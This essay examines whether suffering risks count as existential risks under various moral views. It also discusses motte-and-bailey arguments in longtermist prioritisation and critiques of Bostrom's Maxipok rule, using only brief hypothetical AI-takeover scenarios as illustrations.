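| 2. Extinction by an AI that then runs suffering simulations | 0 / 100 | Yes | Yes (−100) | Yes (−1,200) |
| 3. Permanent global enslavement | 0 / 1 | If it lasts long enough | Yes (−1) | Yes (−12) |
| 4. A universe one quarter suffering, three quarters happy | 75 / 25 | Yes | No, but only just (50) | Yes (−225) |
| 5. A flourishing civilisation that spreads wild-animal or digital suffering | 95 / 5 | Yes | No (90) | Yes (35) |
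| 6. Astronomical suffering, later ended, with most potential intact (constructed) | 90 / 10 | Yes | No (80) | No (−30) |

**Painless extinction** is an existential catastrophe on both views, whether or not one thinks it bad, because extinction is part of the definition. It is not a suffering catastrophe, since it contains no suffering. Aird mentions one speculative exception, in which huge numbers of beings are suffering elsewhere in the universe and humanity could one day have helped them. Human extinction might then count as a suffering catastrophe.

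**The AI that runs simulations** is both a suffering risk and an existential risk. It qualifies as existential under the second half of the definition, because nothing desirable will ever develop. The first half, which refers to the extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life, may not apply, because the AI is arguably a form of such life and it survives. Althaus and Gloor admit that an indifferent AI might accidentally create happy minds as well as unhappy ones. On a symmetric view, this would change the classification only if the happy minds outweighed the unhappy ones by enough to realise half of what humanity could have achieved, which seems unlikely if nobody was aiming for it.

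**Permanent enslavement** is an existential catastrophe on nearly any view. Whether it is also a suffering catastrophe depends on how much suffering it causes. Aird imagines a stable world regime that keeps billions of people in slavery-like conditions in each generation, for many generations. If the regime enslaved a billion people at a time for a billion years, there would be about 10¹⁶ miserable lives, which is surely an astronomical amount of suffering. If an asteroid ended the regime after three hundred years, the enslavement would have been permanent, but the suffering would not have been astronomical.

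The relative definition has the stranger result that a billion years of slavery on Earth would not be an s-risk for someone who expects enough suffering elsewhere. Someone who expects humanity or its machines to spread through the galaxy might expect 10²⁰ miserable lives, and the 10¹⁶ enslaved lives on Earth would be only a ten-thousandth of that.

**The divided universe** comes from the written version of Daniel's talk. On a symmetric view, the suffering quarter cancels one of the three happy quarters, leaving 50 out of 100. Exactly half the attainable value is missing, so the case falls just short of the threshold, and slightly more suffering would push it over. If the happiness were impossible without the suffering, 50 would be the most anyone could have achieved, and there would be no loss. On the suffering-focused view, the same universe is worth 75 − 12 × 25 = −225, far worse than an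 empty one. Anyone who gives suffering even slightly more weight than happiness finds more than half of the value missing, and anyone who gives it more than three times the weight (*k* > 3) would prefer an empty universe.

Aird and Baumann appear to disagree about whether a flourishing civilisation that contains vast suffering is an existential catastrophe. Baumann classes "suffering subroutines", useful pieces of software that can suffer, as an s-risk but not an existential risk. In his last diagram, Aird gives people locking in vast nonhuman suffering as an example of an existential catastrophe. When a reader asked why, he replied that a future with astronomical suffering is probably not close to the best possible one, and that locking it in means humanity can never get close.

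The difference is largely in how much suffering there is relative to happiness. With 5 units of suffering and 95 of happiness, the future keeps 90% of its value on a symmetric view, which is not a drastic loss. If the animals or programs greatly outnumbered the happy beings, as wild animals on Earth outnumber people, the value could be negative on any view and Aird would be right. Falling short of the best possible future is too weak a test, since nearly every future does.

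With an exchange rate of 12, the civilisation is worth 95 − 60 = 35, a loss of 65%, which is enough to meet the rule in the table. Ord also requires that very little potential remain, and a strict reader might think 35% is too much.

**The sixth case**, which nobody offers as a forecast, is designed to separate the amount of suffering from its permanence. An era of astronomical suffering ends, and afterwards humanity can still achieve 90 of the original 100 units. Greaves's sadist, whose victims leave no descendants, is a similar example. The remaining potential is not drastically smaller than before on either view, so the era was not an existential catastrophe. But on the suffering-focused view, the whole future is worth −30, compared with zero for painless extinction. Someone who holds that view would therefore have to call painless extinction an existential catastrophe but not the era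 of suffering, even though they consider the era worse.

On the symmetric view, but not on the other, cases 4 and 5 are suffering risks that are not existential risks. Case 6 is such a risk on both views, so it alone shows that not every suffering risk is an existential risk.

### Subset, overlap or separate class

People have taken three positions on this question, and some have held more than one. Daniel's opening position was that s-risks are "a subclass of existential risk but a distinct subclass", according to the transcript, distinct from extinction risks. He based this on Bostrom's grid, where any outcome further out than extinction on both scales still counts as existential. This reasoning is valid for outcomes that are further out, but the divided universe is not one of them, because it is terrible for a quarter of its inhabitants and very good for the rest.

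The written version of the talk includes a bracketed paragraph, last updated in June 2019, in which Daniel allows that some s-risks may not be existential risks, if humanity could reach its full potential in a future that involves astronomical suffering. His example is the divided universe, and he writes that one can regard it as humanity's full potential only if one thinks its happiness outweighs its suffering. He thus concedes the overlap view, although the title and main text still call s-risks the worst existential risks.

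*Risks of astronomical suffering*, a reference entry that the discussion site LessWrong shares with the Alignment Forum, changed in the opposite direction. According to an early version in its Alignment Forum edit history, "many s-risks" can be considered a form of existential risk, and it is often useful to distinguish between risks that would prevent future populations from existing and risks that would create a large amount of suffering. A later editor replaced this with the unqualified statement that s-risks "are an example of existential risk". That wording was in place by December 2024 and still appears in a copy from April 2026.

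An early version of the entry quoted Bostrom's definition as "curtail [humanity's] potential". Editors later restored the missing adverbs, so the quotation now reads "permanently and drastically curtail". Cases 4, 5 and 6 don't meet the condition those two words add, but nobody qualified the claim to match. Editors also added that the suffering must be "intense". Before that, the entry said that s-risks need not be hyperexistential, because a universe full of mildly unhappy experiences would be an s-risk but very likely not a fate worse than death. It now says that arguably all s-risks are hyperexistential, because a universe full of severe suffering would likely be worse than death.

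This edit fixes the subset view's weakness on severity. The other weakness is that the suffering may exist alongside a great deal of happiness. The entry's examples don't cover this case because its table divides up only "the space of x-risks", which leaves no place for an s-risk that is not an existential risk. Its four boxes contain an AI that kills everyone and simulates suffering alien civilisations, an AI that fills the universe with severe suffering, an AI that only kills everyone, and an AI that keeps humans as pets. Baumann's table has a place for such s-risks because it classifies scenarios separately by whether they are s-risks and whether they are existential risks. Uncontrolled AI is both, an empty universe is only an existential risk, suffering subroutines are only an s-risk, and a utopia is neither.

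The EA Forum's short entry on s-risks defines them as risks of creating suffering on an astronomical scale. It lists "hellish existential catastrophe" among its related entries but doesn't explain how the two are related.

Aird defends the overlap view most fully. He draws global, existential and suffering catastrophes as three partly overlapping circles. Many permanent dystopias and some extinctions are both existential and suffering catastrophes. A global catastrophe, roughly one that kills millions of people or does trillions of dollars of damage, may be neither. A gradual increase in nonhuman suffering may be a suffering catastrophe without affecting death statistics. He notes that the diagram might be wrong for someone with a sufficiently suffering-focused ethics, who might regard anything short of the near-complete eradication of suffering as an existential catastrophe.

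Althaus and Gloor proposed a separate class for suffering risks (s-risks), complaining that Bostrom's definition of existential risk lumps vast suffering together with extinction. That complaint assumes the definition covers vast suffering. They also observed that people often used "existential risk" to mean extinction risk, which left the quality of the future out of the discussion. Their proposal is therefore about which categories are useful, and it is compatible with either of the other positions. Aird calls it a mistake to discuss s-risks as if they were entirely distinct from existential risks. That is fair as a point about definitions, but it isn't an argument against keeping two lists for two kinds of work.

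Listing existential risks and suffering risks separately can lead to double counting, because the AI that runs simulations belongs on both lists. If the chance of an existential catastrophe is 2% and the chance of a suffering catastrophe is 1%, the chance of at least one is 3% only if no outcome counts as both. If every suffering catastrophe would also be existential, the chance is 2%.

### What would make the subset view true

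Every suffering risk would be an existential risk if the suffering were always permanent and always left most of the attainable value unrealised. No definition of suffering risk guarantees either condition.

Take the second premise first, and suppose that a share *s* of the future's resources goes to suffering while everything else goes as well as it possibly could. If the best attainable future is worth 1, this one is worth (1 − *s*) − *ks*. The loss is (1 + *k*)*s*, and it exceeds one half if

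*k* > 1/(2*s*) − 1.

For the divided universe, *s* is a quarter, so it counts as an existential risk if *k* is above 1. If 5% of the future is suffering, *k* has to be above 9, and if 1% is, above 49. Althaus and Gloor give an example in which an event adds 10²⁵ unhappy beings to a future with 10³⁵ happy ones, which they call an s-risk but not an existential risk. Here *s* is about one in ten billion, so *k* would have to be above about five billion for the event to count as an existential risk. They concede in a note that some potential is still lost, in the "rather weak sense" that the unhappy beings could have been happy too. That loss is the 1 in (1 + *k*), and it is negligible next to 10³⁵ happy beings.

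The fixed threshold sets a minimum amount of suffering, not a minimum share. In a larger future, a smaller share is enough to pass the threshold, so the subset view needs a higher exchange rate. The view therefore becomes less plausible the larger one expects the future to be. The relative threshold doesn't solve this problem, because it compares suffering with other expected suffering rather than with the happiness that was possible.

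Only a view on which no amount of happiness makes up for severe suffering counts every s-risk as an existential risk, however small the share of suffering. Baumann describes one such view, that a cosmic future is valuable only if it contains no severe suffering. If "potential" means the potential for such a future, then every s-risk is an existential risk by definition.

Even this argument needs the premise about permanence. History already contains severe suffering, so someone with this view can only ask whether the future from now on will be free of suffering. But people who live just after the catastrophe in case 6 can ask the same question, and a future without suffering is still possible for them. So the era, though appalling, did not destroy the potential.

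S-risks may tend to be permanent in practice, even if they need not be in principle. DiGiovanni discusses "persistent states", conditions that last a very long time once the world enters them, and describes two ways the world could enter one that is prone to suffering. Civilisations might spread between the stars before they have thought hard about their values, and the distances would then make it very difficult to coordinate on anything. Or AI systems might permanently disempower humans and then cause suffering in pursuit of their own goals. DiGiovanni argues that, either way, futures with s-risks tend to be ones no longer guided by typical human values. If that is right, most of the probability of an s-risk lies in cases like 2 and 3, which are both s-risks and existential risks. Calling s-risks existential would then usually be accurate, as an empirical generalisation about which futures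 are likely.

Factory farming, the example that writers on s-risks use most, counts against this. According to figures DiGiovanni cites, it killed at least 10 billion land animals a year from 1970 onwards and about 70 billion a year by 2020. Baumann stresses that it came from economic incentives and indifference, not malice. Humans remained in control throughout, and by many measures their own lives improved. The fifth case in the table is a larger version, run by a prosperous civilisation on many planets. It would be an s-risk, but on a symmetric view it need not be an existential risk.

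## How the argument can slide from the broad sense to the narrow one

People who agree on a definition of "existential risk" can still slip from the broad sense of the term to the narrow one. Critics call this a motte and bailey. Whether they are right depends partly on what "motte and bailey" means, and people have used that phrase in several ways.

### Where the phrase comes from

The philosopher Nicholas Shackel (2005), in *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology*, named the manoeuvre after the motte-and-bailey, a type of medieval castle. The motte is a stone tower on a mound, easy to defend but miserable to live in. The bailey is the land around it, where people want to live but have little more than a ditch to protect them. They retreat to the tower when attackers come in force and return to the bailey when the attackers give up. The bailey represents a doctrine that its supporters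 want but can't easily defend, and the motte represents a duller one that they can.

One of Shackel's examples is Michel Foucault's writing on truth. Foucault claimed that truth "is already power", which sounds like a radical discovery. He also wrote that we should understand "truth" as a system of procedures for producing and circulating statements. When Shackel substitutes this definition for the word throughout a long passage, the radical claims become ordinary remarks about social institutions. An admirer can enjoy the radical version and point to the definition when somebody attacks it.

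This looks like equivocation, the use of a word in two senses in an argument that works only if the sense stays the same. "Only man is rational, no woman is a man, so no woman is rational" is a textbook case. *A Motte and Bailey Ambiguity* (2016), a blog post about the concept, attributes to Shackel the view that the shift usually happens by equivocation. It is easy to read his paper that way, because its simplest motte and bailey is what he calls a Troll's Truism, an ambiguous sentence that is trivially true in one sense and false but exciting in another.

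In a later clarification, however, he rejected this reading and accepted that he might be partly to blame for it. Equivocation is a fault in an argument, whereas a motte and bailey is a body of doctrine, and people can move from one part of it to another without changing the meaning of any word. To show that someone has committed a fallacy, you need a single argument to examine, but the charge of holding a motte and bailey can apply to a whole group, in which some members defend the safe claims and others rely on that defence to put forward the bold ones.

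Scott Alexander's blog post *All In All, Another Brick In The Motte* (2014) helped to popularize the idea. He describes people who make a bold statement, retreat to an obvious one when challenged, and return to the bold one when the argument is over. In one of his examples, critics accuse a community of defining "rationality" as whatever helps you achieve your goals, which nobody could object to, and then treating agreement as a reason to learn Bayesian statistics. In another, people say that a "singularity" is certain because the word only means a time when technology is unimaginably different, but otherwise use it to mean an explosion of machine intelligence, which is more specific and much less certain.

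### The exchange of September 2022

The charge about existential risk came up in an argument over William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, a popular introduction to longtermism, the view that we should give great weight to how our actions affect the far future. In *My take on What We Owe The Future*, Lifland (2022) agreed that future people matter but thought the book was unclear about priorities and wrong about some of them. MacAskill put the chance of a takeover this century by AI systems with the wrong goals at about 3%, while Lifland put it at about 35%.

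He worried that people who discovered effective altruism through the book would feel "bait-and-switched" on finding that most people they met considered AI the biggest priority. In the comments under the review, he said that it would be intellectually dishonest to win politicians over to a general longtermist platform while caring mostly about AI. (He later added that he had no reason to doubt MacAskill's honesty and was concerned about framing.) So he already accepted the principle behind the objection he was about to receive.

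On 16 September, Michael Dickens commented that reducing existential risk isn't the only way to influence the long-term future, and that an introductory book did well not to insist on it. He thought longtermists had settled on existential risk too quickly, though he still ranked it first. Lifland replied the next day that influencing AI was probably the most important way to affect the long-term future, whether the aim was called reducing x-risk, reducing s-risk or something else. He thought "x-risk" was the most natural term. He was also concerned about s-risks and about bad values becoming permanent, but wrote that these "can be thought of as a class of x-risks".

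A week later a commenter with the username antimonyanthony, apparently Anthony DiGiovanni, objected to this last remark. The commenter wrote that most people who talk about x-risks seem to mean only "extinction or permanent human disempowerment", and worried that they include s-risks when they want others' support but then discuss x-risks as if s-risks weren't among them. The commenter added that this problem remains even though the "dictionary definition" of x-risks includes s-risks.

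Another commenter, Pablo (apparently Pablo Stafforini), called this a valid concern and raised a separate one, that it isn't clear that all s-risks are x-risks, because that depends on how one understands "astronomical suffering" and "human potential". Pablo suggested the term "hellish existential catastrophe" for cases that are both.

Lifland said openly that AI was his priority and that he didn't mind what people called the goal, and he did not use suffering risks to recruit anyone. But one passage of his review leaves out the worst futures. MacAskill wrote that it is a mistake to treat AI takeover as a form of extinction, because the AI systems would continue civilisation, and it is an open question how good or bad their civilisation would be. Lifland replied that more than 90% of such takeovers would cause extinction or have practically the same effect, since they would destroy humanity's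 potential. Elsewhere in the review he describes the likely results as worlds with almost no value.

Lifland is right if the measure is lost potential, which has no values below zero, but a takeover that led to mass torture would still be far worse than extinction. This difference disappears from the analysis if people ask only how likely humanity is to lose its potential, even if nobody means to hide it.

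### The argument premise by premise

Neither commenter set out the suspect argument formally, but it would go something like this:

1. Reducing existential risk (in the broad sense) matters on nearly every impartial moral view.
2. Programme P reduces existential risk (in the narrow sense).
3. Therefore, P matters on nearly every impartial moral view.

An impartial view gives equal weight to everyone's interests, whoever they are and whenever they live. In conversation, people leave out the words in brackets, and the remaining argument looks valid.

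Alexander recommends banning the disputed word and saying what it stands for. With that done, the first premise is that preventing extinction, permanent disempowerment and universes of agony matters on nearly every impartial view, and the second is that P prevents extinction and disempowerment. It doesn't follow that P matters on nearly every impartial view. People with very different values can endorse the first premise because each cares about something on the list. Someone with a symmetric view may care most about extinction, while someone with a strongly suffering-focused view may care only about the agony.

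Using the broad sense throughout doesn't fix the argument. Suppose P makes extinction less likely and a good future more likely, and changes nothing else. Then P reduces existential risk in the broad sense, because that sense includes extinction, but the conclusion still doesn't follow.

A similar argument about cancer shows the mistake. Nearly everyone has a selfish reason to want less cancer, and a certain drug prevents prostate cancer, but it would be wrong to conclude that nearly everyone has a selfish reason to want the drug, because half the population has no prostate. The argument assumes that a reason to reduce a whole class is also a reason to reduce each of its parts. It fails even though "cancer" has the same meaning throughout and prostate cancer is a cancer.

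A speaker can use "existential risk" precisely and still move from a claim about the whole class to a claim about one of its members. This may be the best explanation of why the dictionary definition doesn't help. Equivocation is therefore only part of the problem. Ambiguity makes the mistake harder to notice, but clarifying the term doesn't prevent it.

The narrow sense excludes hellish futures that humans create through cruelty or indifference while they remain in charge. It includes a future in which an AI takes over and then fills the universe with suffering, but only as one more case of disempowerment. An analyst can therefore count that future when estimating the total risk and still give it no extra weight for the suffering when choosing projects.

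What would repair the argument? Let *e* be the amount by which P reduces the probability of painless extinction, and *h* the amount by which it reduces the probability of a universe of agony. Let *L*ₑ and *L*ₕ be how much worse these outcomes are, on a given moral view, than the future we should otherwise expect. Leaving disempowerment aside, the value of P on that view is roughly

*e* × *L*ₑ + *h* × *L*ₕ.

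On a symmetric view that expects a happy future, *L*ₑ is enormous, so P is very valuable even if *h* is zero. On a view that expects more suffering than happiness can justify, *L*ₑ is zero or negative, so any case for P has to come from *h*. The premise that P reduces existential risk in the narrow sense is about *e*, not *h*, and *h* might even be negative if some of the futures that P saves turn out to be hellish.

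An advocate could fill the gap with the moral premise that preventing extinction and disempowerment matters on nearly every impartial view, even if neither involves agony. Some suffering-focused views deny this about extinction, but the advocate may think those views too implausible or too rare to matter. If so, suffering risks aren't needed to make the first premise true, and the advocate could leave them out of the case for P.

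The advocate could also fill the gap with the empirical premise that P reduces the chance of hellish futures by enough to matter to people who care mainly about those. This would save the original conclusion, but it is a substantial claim about P and needs its own evidence. Alternatively, the advocate can accept the weaker conclusion that P matters on views that consider extinction or disempowerment very bad. That is enough for many purposes, because a great many people hold such views, but it doesn't cover everyone who accepted the first premise.

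### Whether the label fits

The broad sense is easier to defend than the narrow one because it requires people to accept less, even though the safe position in the motte-and-bailey metaphor is a small tower and the contestable one is the larger area of land around it. People can more easily agree that a long list of disasters contains something worth preventing than agree on which disaster to work on. In Alexander's examples, "rationality" and "singularity" each have a wide definition that anyone can accept and also name a specific programme.

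The order of events fits the motte-and-bailey pattern less well. Alexander's speaker starts with the bold claim and retreats only under attack, while the people in antimonyanthony's comment start with the safe claim to win support, then move to the narrow agenda whether or not anyone attacks them. The later clarification of the concept allows for this order, because it names "motte, therefore bailey" as the crudest fallacy that such a doctrine makes possible. Still, "bait and switch" might be a more natural name.

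A defender of effective altruism, answering a similar accusation about a different doctrine, proposed two tests for whether such an accusation is fair. The first is whether the advocate would be satisfied if you accepted only the safe claim, and the second is whether the advocate needs the bolder claim to do what they recommend. For example, if a donor is convinced by the broad case for reducing existential risk, she might give all her money to preventing hellish futures and none to preventing extinction. An advocate who is delighted by this was not using suffering risks just to win support for preventing extinction, while one who tells her that she has missed the point was relying on more than the broad case.

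By the second test, an advocate whose programme is justified only if extinction is very bad does need the contestable claim. Relying on that claim is not dishonest if the advocate says they are doing so.

Shackel was writing about devices he considered dishonest, but an argument can slip from the broad sense to the narrow one without any dishonesty. For example, a lecturer might teach Bostrom's definition because it is standard, a forecaster might estimate only the probability of extinction because it is easier to tell whether extinction has happened, and a foundation might read both and fund whatever lowers the forecaster's estimate. All three would be acting reasonably and none would have contradicted themselves, but the foundation would be justifying its spending by a definition that covers far more than the spending addresses.

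The everyday meaning of "existential" makes this slide easier. When people call a war "existential" for a country, they mean that the country might cease to exist, not that it might survive in a terrible condition. Someone who learns the technical definition once but hears the word used in its everyday sense all the time will tend to drift back to that sense.

The original concept of a motte and bailey covers this case, because a doctrine can belong to a group. But the phrase now suggests trickery, which the case doesn't deserve, and it also suggests that the doctrine has been defeated. Shackel wrote that diagnosing a philosophical doctrine as a motte and bailey is "invariably fatal", and *A Motte and Bailey Ambiguity* cites this as one of the strong claims that obscurities in his account complicate. The claim is certainly too strong here. Showing that someone reached a conclusion by a bad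 argument doesn't show that the conclusion is false, so P may still be an excellent programme.

### What defenders can reply

Defenders can point out that the broad definition is public and much older than the complaint. Bostrom published his version in 2002, before the term "s-risk" existed, so he can't have widened the category to attract people who worry about suffering risks.

This is a good answer to the suspicion that somebody designed the category to lure people in, but it is weaker evidence that listeners know what they are agreeing to. Convergence Analysis collected the prominent definitions and still found it useful to explain three distinctions that are "arguably obvious" but often overlooked. Greaves observes that people increasingly appeal to existential catastrophe when they discuss emerging technologies, although it is not completely clear what the notion means. If a philosopher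 who has surveyed the definitions finds the notion unclear, we can't expect a newcomer to notice when a speaker drops part of it.

A more substantial reply is that much of the same work reduces both risks. An AI that takes control from humanity might also cause suffering on a vast scale, so preventing the takeover would reduce both. Lifland evidently had something like this in mind when he said that AI was the most important lever under either description. This reply supplies the empirical premise that the argument lacked, but advocates have to establish it for each programme separately. It is plausible for some work on AI, and much less so for deflecting asteroids, which would keep humanity alive without making vast suffering in its future any less likely.

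Some other comments under Lifland's review suggest a defence based on how hard it is to explain anything to a wide audience. Peter Hartree wrote that even people who say only what they believe have to make big decisions about emphasis, order and terminology. John Halstead asked whether MacAskill's book and Ord's *The Precipice* might work well together, for different readers at different stages. Similarly, an introduction could describe the whole class of existential risks and a later work could concentrate on one part of it. That seems fair if the later author explains the choice, because readers who aren't told why the hellish futures were left out can't judge whether the omission was reasonable.

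Suffering risks may also be of little use for winning support. One Forum commenter guessed, stressing that it was only a guess, that many people talk about x-risk because it sounds less bizarre than an AI that tortures humanity forever. If that is right, advocates leave the worst futures out of their recruiting as well as their priorities. Someone who cares about suffering might then have reason to complain of neglect, but the charge of a motte and bailey would fail.

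antimonyanthony wrote that a motte and bailey "can happen", but gave no example. A defender might say that the critic has attributed the carelessness of a few speakers to everyone. Alexander calls this mistake "weak-manning", which means attacking a real but unrepresentative opponent, and describes it as the mirror image of the motte and bailey. He predicts that people who know both terms will accuse each other of them indefinitely. He advises settling which proposition is under discussion. In this case, that would be a claim about what P does and for whom it matters.

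Priorities may also have moved since 2022. Hutchinson (2026), in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, has the impression that longtermists now give significantly more priority to risks other than extinction, especially those from AI. Her possible reasons include the speed of AI progress, worries about how the United States is governed, and a sense that it may be easier than previously thought to make AI systems pursue the right goals. She also finds sociological explanations plausible, so she is unsure how far to change her own views. Such a shift doesn't necessarily mean more attention to suffering, because non-extinction risks also include permanent disempowerment, which the narrow sense already covers.

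### The same charge against suffering risks

People who work on suffering risks have faced this accusation in reverse. In another discussion on the EA Forum, a critic complained that the formal definition of an s-risk sets a very low bar, while people discussing s-risks rely on hellish examples. The critic was objecting to the fixed threshold, which even a utopia with occasional headaches can exceed. People imagine endless torture when they hear "s-risk", and then give the same importance to events that are many orders of magnitude smaller.

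The critic contrasted this with existential risk, which by definition involves a drastic loss of potential, so all existential catastrophes are "in the same ballpark of importance". If existential risk were defined the same way as s-risk, it would include any loss of welfare much larger than all the welfare that has existed on Earth so far. Delaying the settlement of space by a few minutes, so that humanity reached one star system fewer out of 10²⁰, would then qualify. The critic called such losses "nano-x-risks" and thought nobody should put them in the same category as extinction.

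The mirror-image argument would be that preventing a universe of agony is overwhelmingly important, that some project reduces s-risk, and that the project is therefore overwhelmingly important. This argument slides from the narrow class to the wide one, because the agreement concerns the worst s-risks and the conclusion extends to all of them.

A comment on the LessWrong post *S-risks: why they are the worst existential risks* comes close to this. The commenter reasoned that focusing on s-risks was correct because an s-risk outcome, even one in which some people stay happy, could be more than a million times worse than an x-risk outcome without being a million times less likely. On some moral views that comparison might hold for the universe of agony, but it doesn't hold for every outcome that meets the fixed threshold.

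Another commenter there rejected the factor of a million for a different reason. They argued that someone unsure which moral view is right should divide the expected badness of one outcome by the expected badness of the other, rather than average the ratios from each view.

Suppose you give equal credence to two views, with invented numbers for how bad each outcome is. On one, extinction has a badness of 100 and the hell 200, so the hell is twice as bad. On the other, extinction has a badness of 0.001 and the hell 2,000, so the hell is 2 million times as bad. The average of the two ratios is about a million. But the average badness is about 50 for extinction and 1,100 for the hell, which makes the hell only about 22 times as bad. This assumes that both views can share a single scale, which is disputed.

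In the Forum discussion, one participant doubted that anybody had headaches in mind and suggested imagining a future that contained a hell but also billions of times more happy people. Some people who work on s-risks would consider that future terrible because they hold "lexical" views, on which no amount of happiness or milder suffering can outweigh the worst kind of suffering. The critic replied that, even on a lexical view, such a future would matter almost not at all compared with one where one person in a hundred or a thousand was tortured. If both futures had a real chance of happening, the critic argued, someone who cares only about suffering should work on preventing the one with more torture and practically ignore the other.

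The main reply to the critic was that the complaint is "fair enough", but that the definition of existential risk is just as frustratingly broad on suffering-focused views and many other asymmetric views, because it puts extinction in the same category as a permanent dystopia. Extinction is a critical loss only if one values humanity's potential in a particular way, or accepts certain moral rules that are no more obvious than that valuation.

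If suffering counts as much as an equal amount of happiness (an exchange rate of 1), the universe of agony might be twice as great a loss as extinction, so the two are comparable. If suffering counts 12 times as much, extinction might not be a loss at all, and the two would have little in common except the label "existential risk".

The answer doesn't refute the critic, and the complaint about headaches is the stronger of the two. A threshold that admits headaches produces a badly mixed category on every moral view, even one that considers only suffering, whereas existential risk is a badly mixed category only for people who give suffering considerable extra weight. The Center on Long-Term Risk's later, relative threshold resolves most of the complaint about headaches. The complaint about existential risk is easier to miss, because people who hold a symmetric view can use the term for years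 without running into the problem.

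## When the difference changes what to do

Whether people use "existential risk" to mean the risk of extinction or the risk of a hellish future matters mainly when a project changes the two by different proportions. Someone who adds the two risks together may then rank projects in the wrong order, or support one that makes things worse by their own standards.

### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that there is an 80% chance the future is good, an 18% chance humanity goes painlessly extinct and a 2% chance the future is hellish. Total existential risk, in the broad sense, is then 20%.

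The good future is worth 100 and extinction 0 on both moral views. The hellish future is worth −100 on a symmetric view and −5,000 on a suffering-focused one. (If it contains 100 units of suffering and no happiness, −5,000 corresponds to an exchange rate of 50.) The expected value of the future is then 78 on the symmetric view and −20 on the suffering-focused one.

Suppose three projects cost the same. The first is a refuge where some people could survive a disaster that killed everyone else. It moves 2 percentage points of probability from extinction to survival. The refuge wouldn't make the survivors' descendants kinder or crueller, so those 2 points split between good and hellish futures in the same ratio as before, 80 to 2. The second project makes a hellish future more likely to end early, which moves 1 point from that future to extinction. The third reduces the risks of extinction and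 of a hellish future by a tenth each.

| Project | Good / extinction / hellish (%) | Change in total existential risk (points) | Change in value, symmetric view | Change in value, suffering-focused view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 / 18 / 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Refuge | 81.95 / 16 / 2.05 | −1.95 | +1.90 | −0.49 |
| Hellish future to extinction | 80 / 19 / 1 | 0 | +1 | +50 |
| Both risks cut by a tenth | 82 / 16.2 / 1.8 | −2 | +2.2 | +12 |

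On the suffering-focused view, the refuge gains 1.95 from the extra chance of a good future and loses 2.44 from the extra chance of a hellish one. A good future is 40 times as likely as a hellish one, so the refuge does harm only if the hellish future is more than 40 times as bad as the good one is good. Someone who used the earlier exchange rate of 12 would still favour the refuge, which would have a net value of +1.37.

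The choice depends as much on the forecast as on the ethics. In the example, about 2.4% of the futures in which humanity survives are hellish. If the figure were 1.5%, the threshold would rise from 40 to about 66, and the person who considers the hellish future 50 times as bad would want the refuge after all.

The second project is an improvement on both moral views. Even on the symmetric view, moving a percentage point from the hellish future to extinction is worth 1, slightly more than the 0.95 gained by each point the refuge moves. But the project leaves total existential risk at 20%, so anyone who looks only at the total will conclude that it achieves nothing. In the narrow sense of existential risk, it may even look harmful, because the risk appears to rise from 18% to 19% if humans stay in charge of the hellish future.

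Suppose a foundation funds whatever most reduces total existential risk. It would choose the third project first, then the refuge, and never the second. This is the right order for a donor with a symmetric view. A donor with a suffering-focused view would want the second project first and would pay to avoid the refuge. If she gave to the foundation because "existential risk" included hellish futures, her money has gone to something she opposes. The earlier argument was invalid because of the same step, from a whole class to one of its members.

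### Maxipok

Bostrom's best-known rule of thumb, maxipok, amounts to ranking projects by the total. Under this rule, someone acting out of impersonal concern for humanity should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. In the example, only the good future is OK, so only the 80% matters.

Bostrom presents Maxipok as an aid to setting priorities and says it is not absolute. Altruism is scarce, he argues, and people shouldn't waste it on projects that feel good but achieve little. If existential safety does many orders of magnitude more expected good than the alternatives, a simple rule that favours it will rarely be far wrong. This argument is persuasive when the alternative is an ordinary charity, but less so when both options concern the whole future, as all three projects do.

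Bostrom also distinguishes Maxipok from "maximin", the rule of choosing the action with the best worst-case outcome. Since we can never rule out extinction, he thinks maximin would imply that we should all enjoy ourselves as if it were imminent.

Putting hellish futures first doesn't require maximin. The suffering-focused figures in the table come from multiplying each outcome's value by its probability, as the symmetric ones do. In the 2017 talk published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, Daniel himself rejects the argument that we should prevent s-risks because they are the worst risks and we should prevent the worst risks. He points out that it leaves out how probable a risk is, how easy it is to reduce and how many people are already working on it.

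The second project fits Bostrom's remark that one existential catastrophe can be beneficial if it prevents a worse one. That benefit still doesn't count under maxipok, because neither catastrophe is an OK outcome.

### The case against Maxipok

The most developed criticism of Maxipok is *Beyond Existential Risk*, which William MacAskill and Guive Assadi published in January 2026. They mainly object that the rule ignores differences between futures that avoid catastrophe.

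They imagine that small terrorist groups have acquired biological weapons that could kill everyone. A strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0%, but it would also permanently entrench authoritarian control and make civilisation 5% less valuable at all future times. Anyone who followed Maxipok would choose the world government. If a future with neither extinction nor the world government is worth 100, that means accepting a guaranteed value of 95 instead of an expected value of 99.

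To analyse such cases, they compare an action *x* with a baseline action *b*, in which one simply wastes the time or money. Let *P* be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and *K* the expected value of the future if we do avoid it. The action's overall impact is then

(*P*ₓ − *P*_b)*K*_b + *P*ₓ(*K*ₓ − *K*_b).

They call the first part "existential impact", the value gained by making catastrophe less likely, and the second part "trajectory impact", the value gained by improving futures without a catastrophe. For the world government, existential impact is (1 − 0.99) × 100 = 1 and trajectory impact is 1 × (95 − 100) = −5, so the total is −4.

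Maxipok would be safe to follow if trajectory impact were always small, and MacAskill and Assadi think its defenders implicitly assume this. Under this assumption, which they call Dichotomy, possible futures fall into two clusters, one with value near zero and the other with very high value, with little in between, and nothing we do can change that pattern. Bostrom had written that the concept of existential risk is most useful when likely scenarios divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones.

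Futures might cluster like this because any reasonably good civilisation will keep improving until it is close to ideal. A society that achieved 1% of the possible value would then eventually achieve 90%. MacAskill and Assadi offer the counterexample of an immortal dictator who learns what is morally valuable and doesn't care, or who deliberately avoids finding out.

Another possibility is that the best use of resources is more than a thousand times as good as nearly all other likely uses, so any future without it is worth almost nothing by comparison. They remain agnostic about this. In one survey they cite, over half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But the perceived intensity of light and sound grows only with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, and pleasure may work similarly.

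They also argue that groups with different values might divide up space. If a third of the resources went to people who used them perfectly and the rest were wasted, the future would have about a third of its possible value and so fall in neither cluster. Someone unsure whether Dichotomy is true should also expect a range of outcomes less sharply divided than Dichotomy requires.

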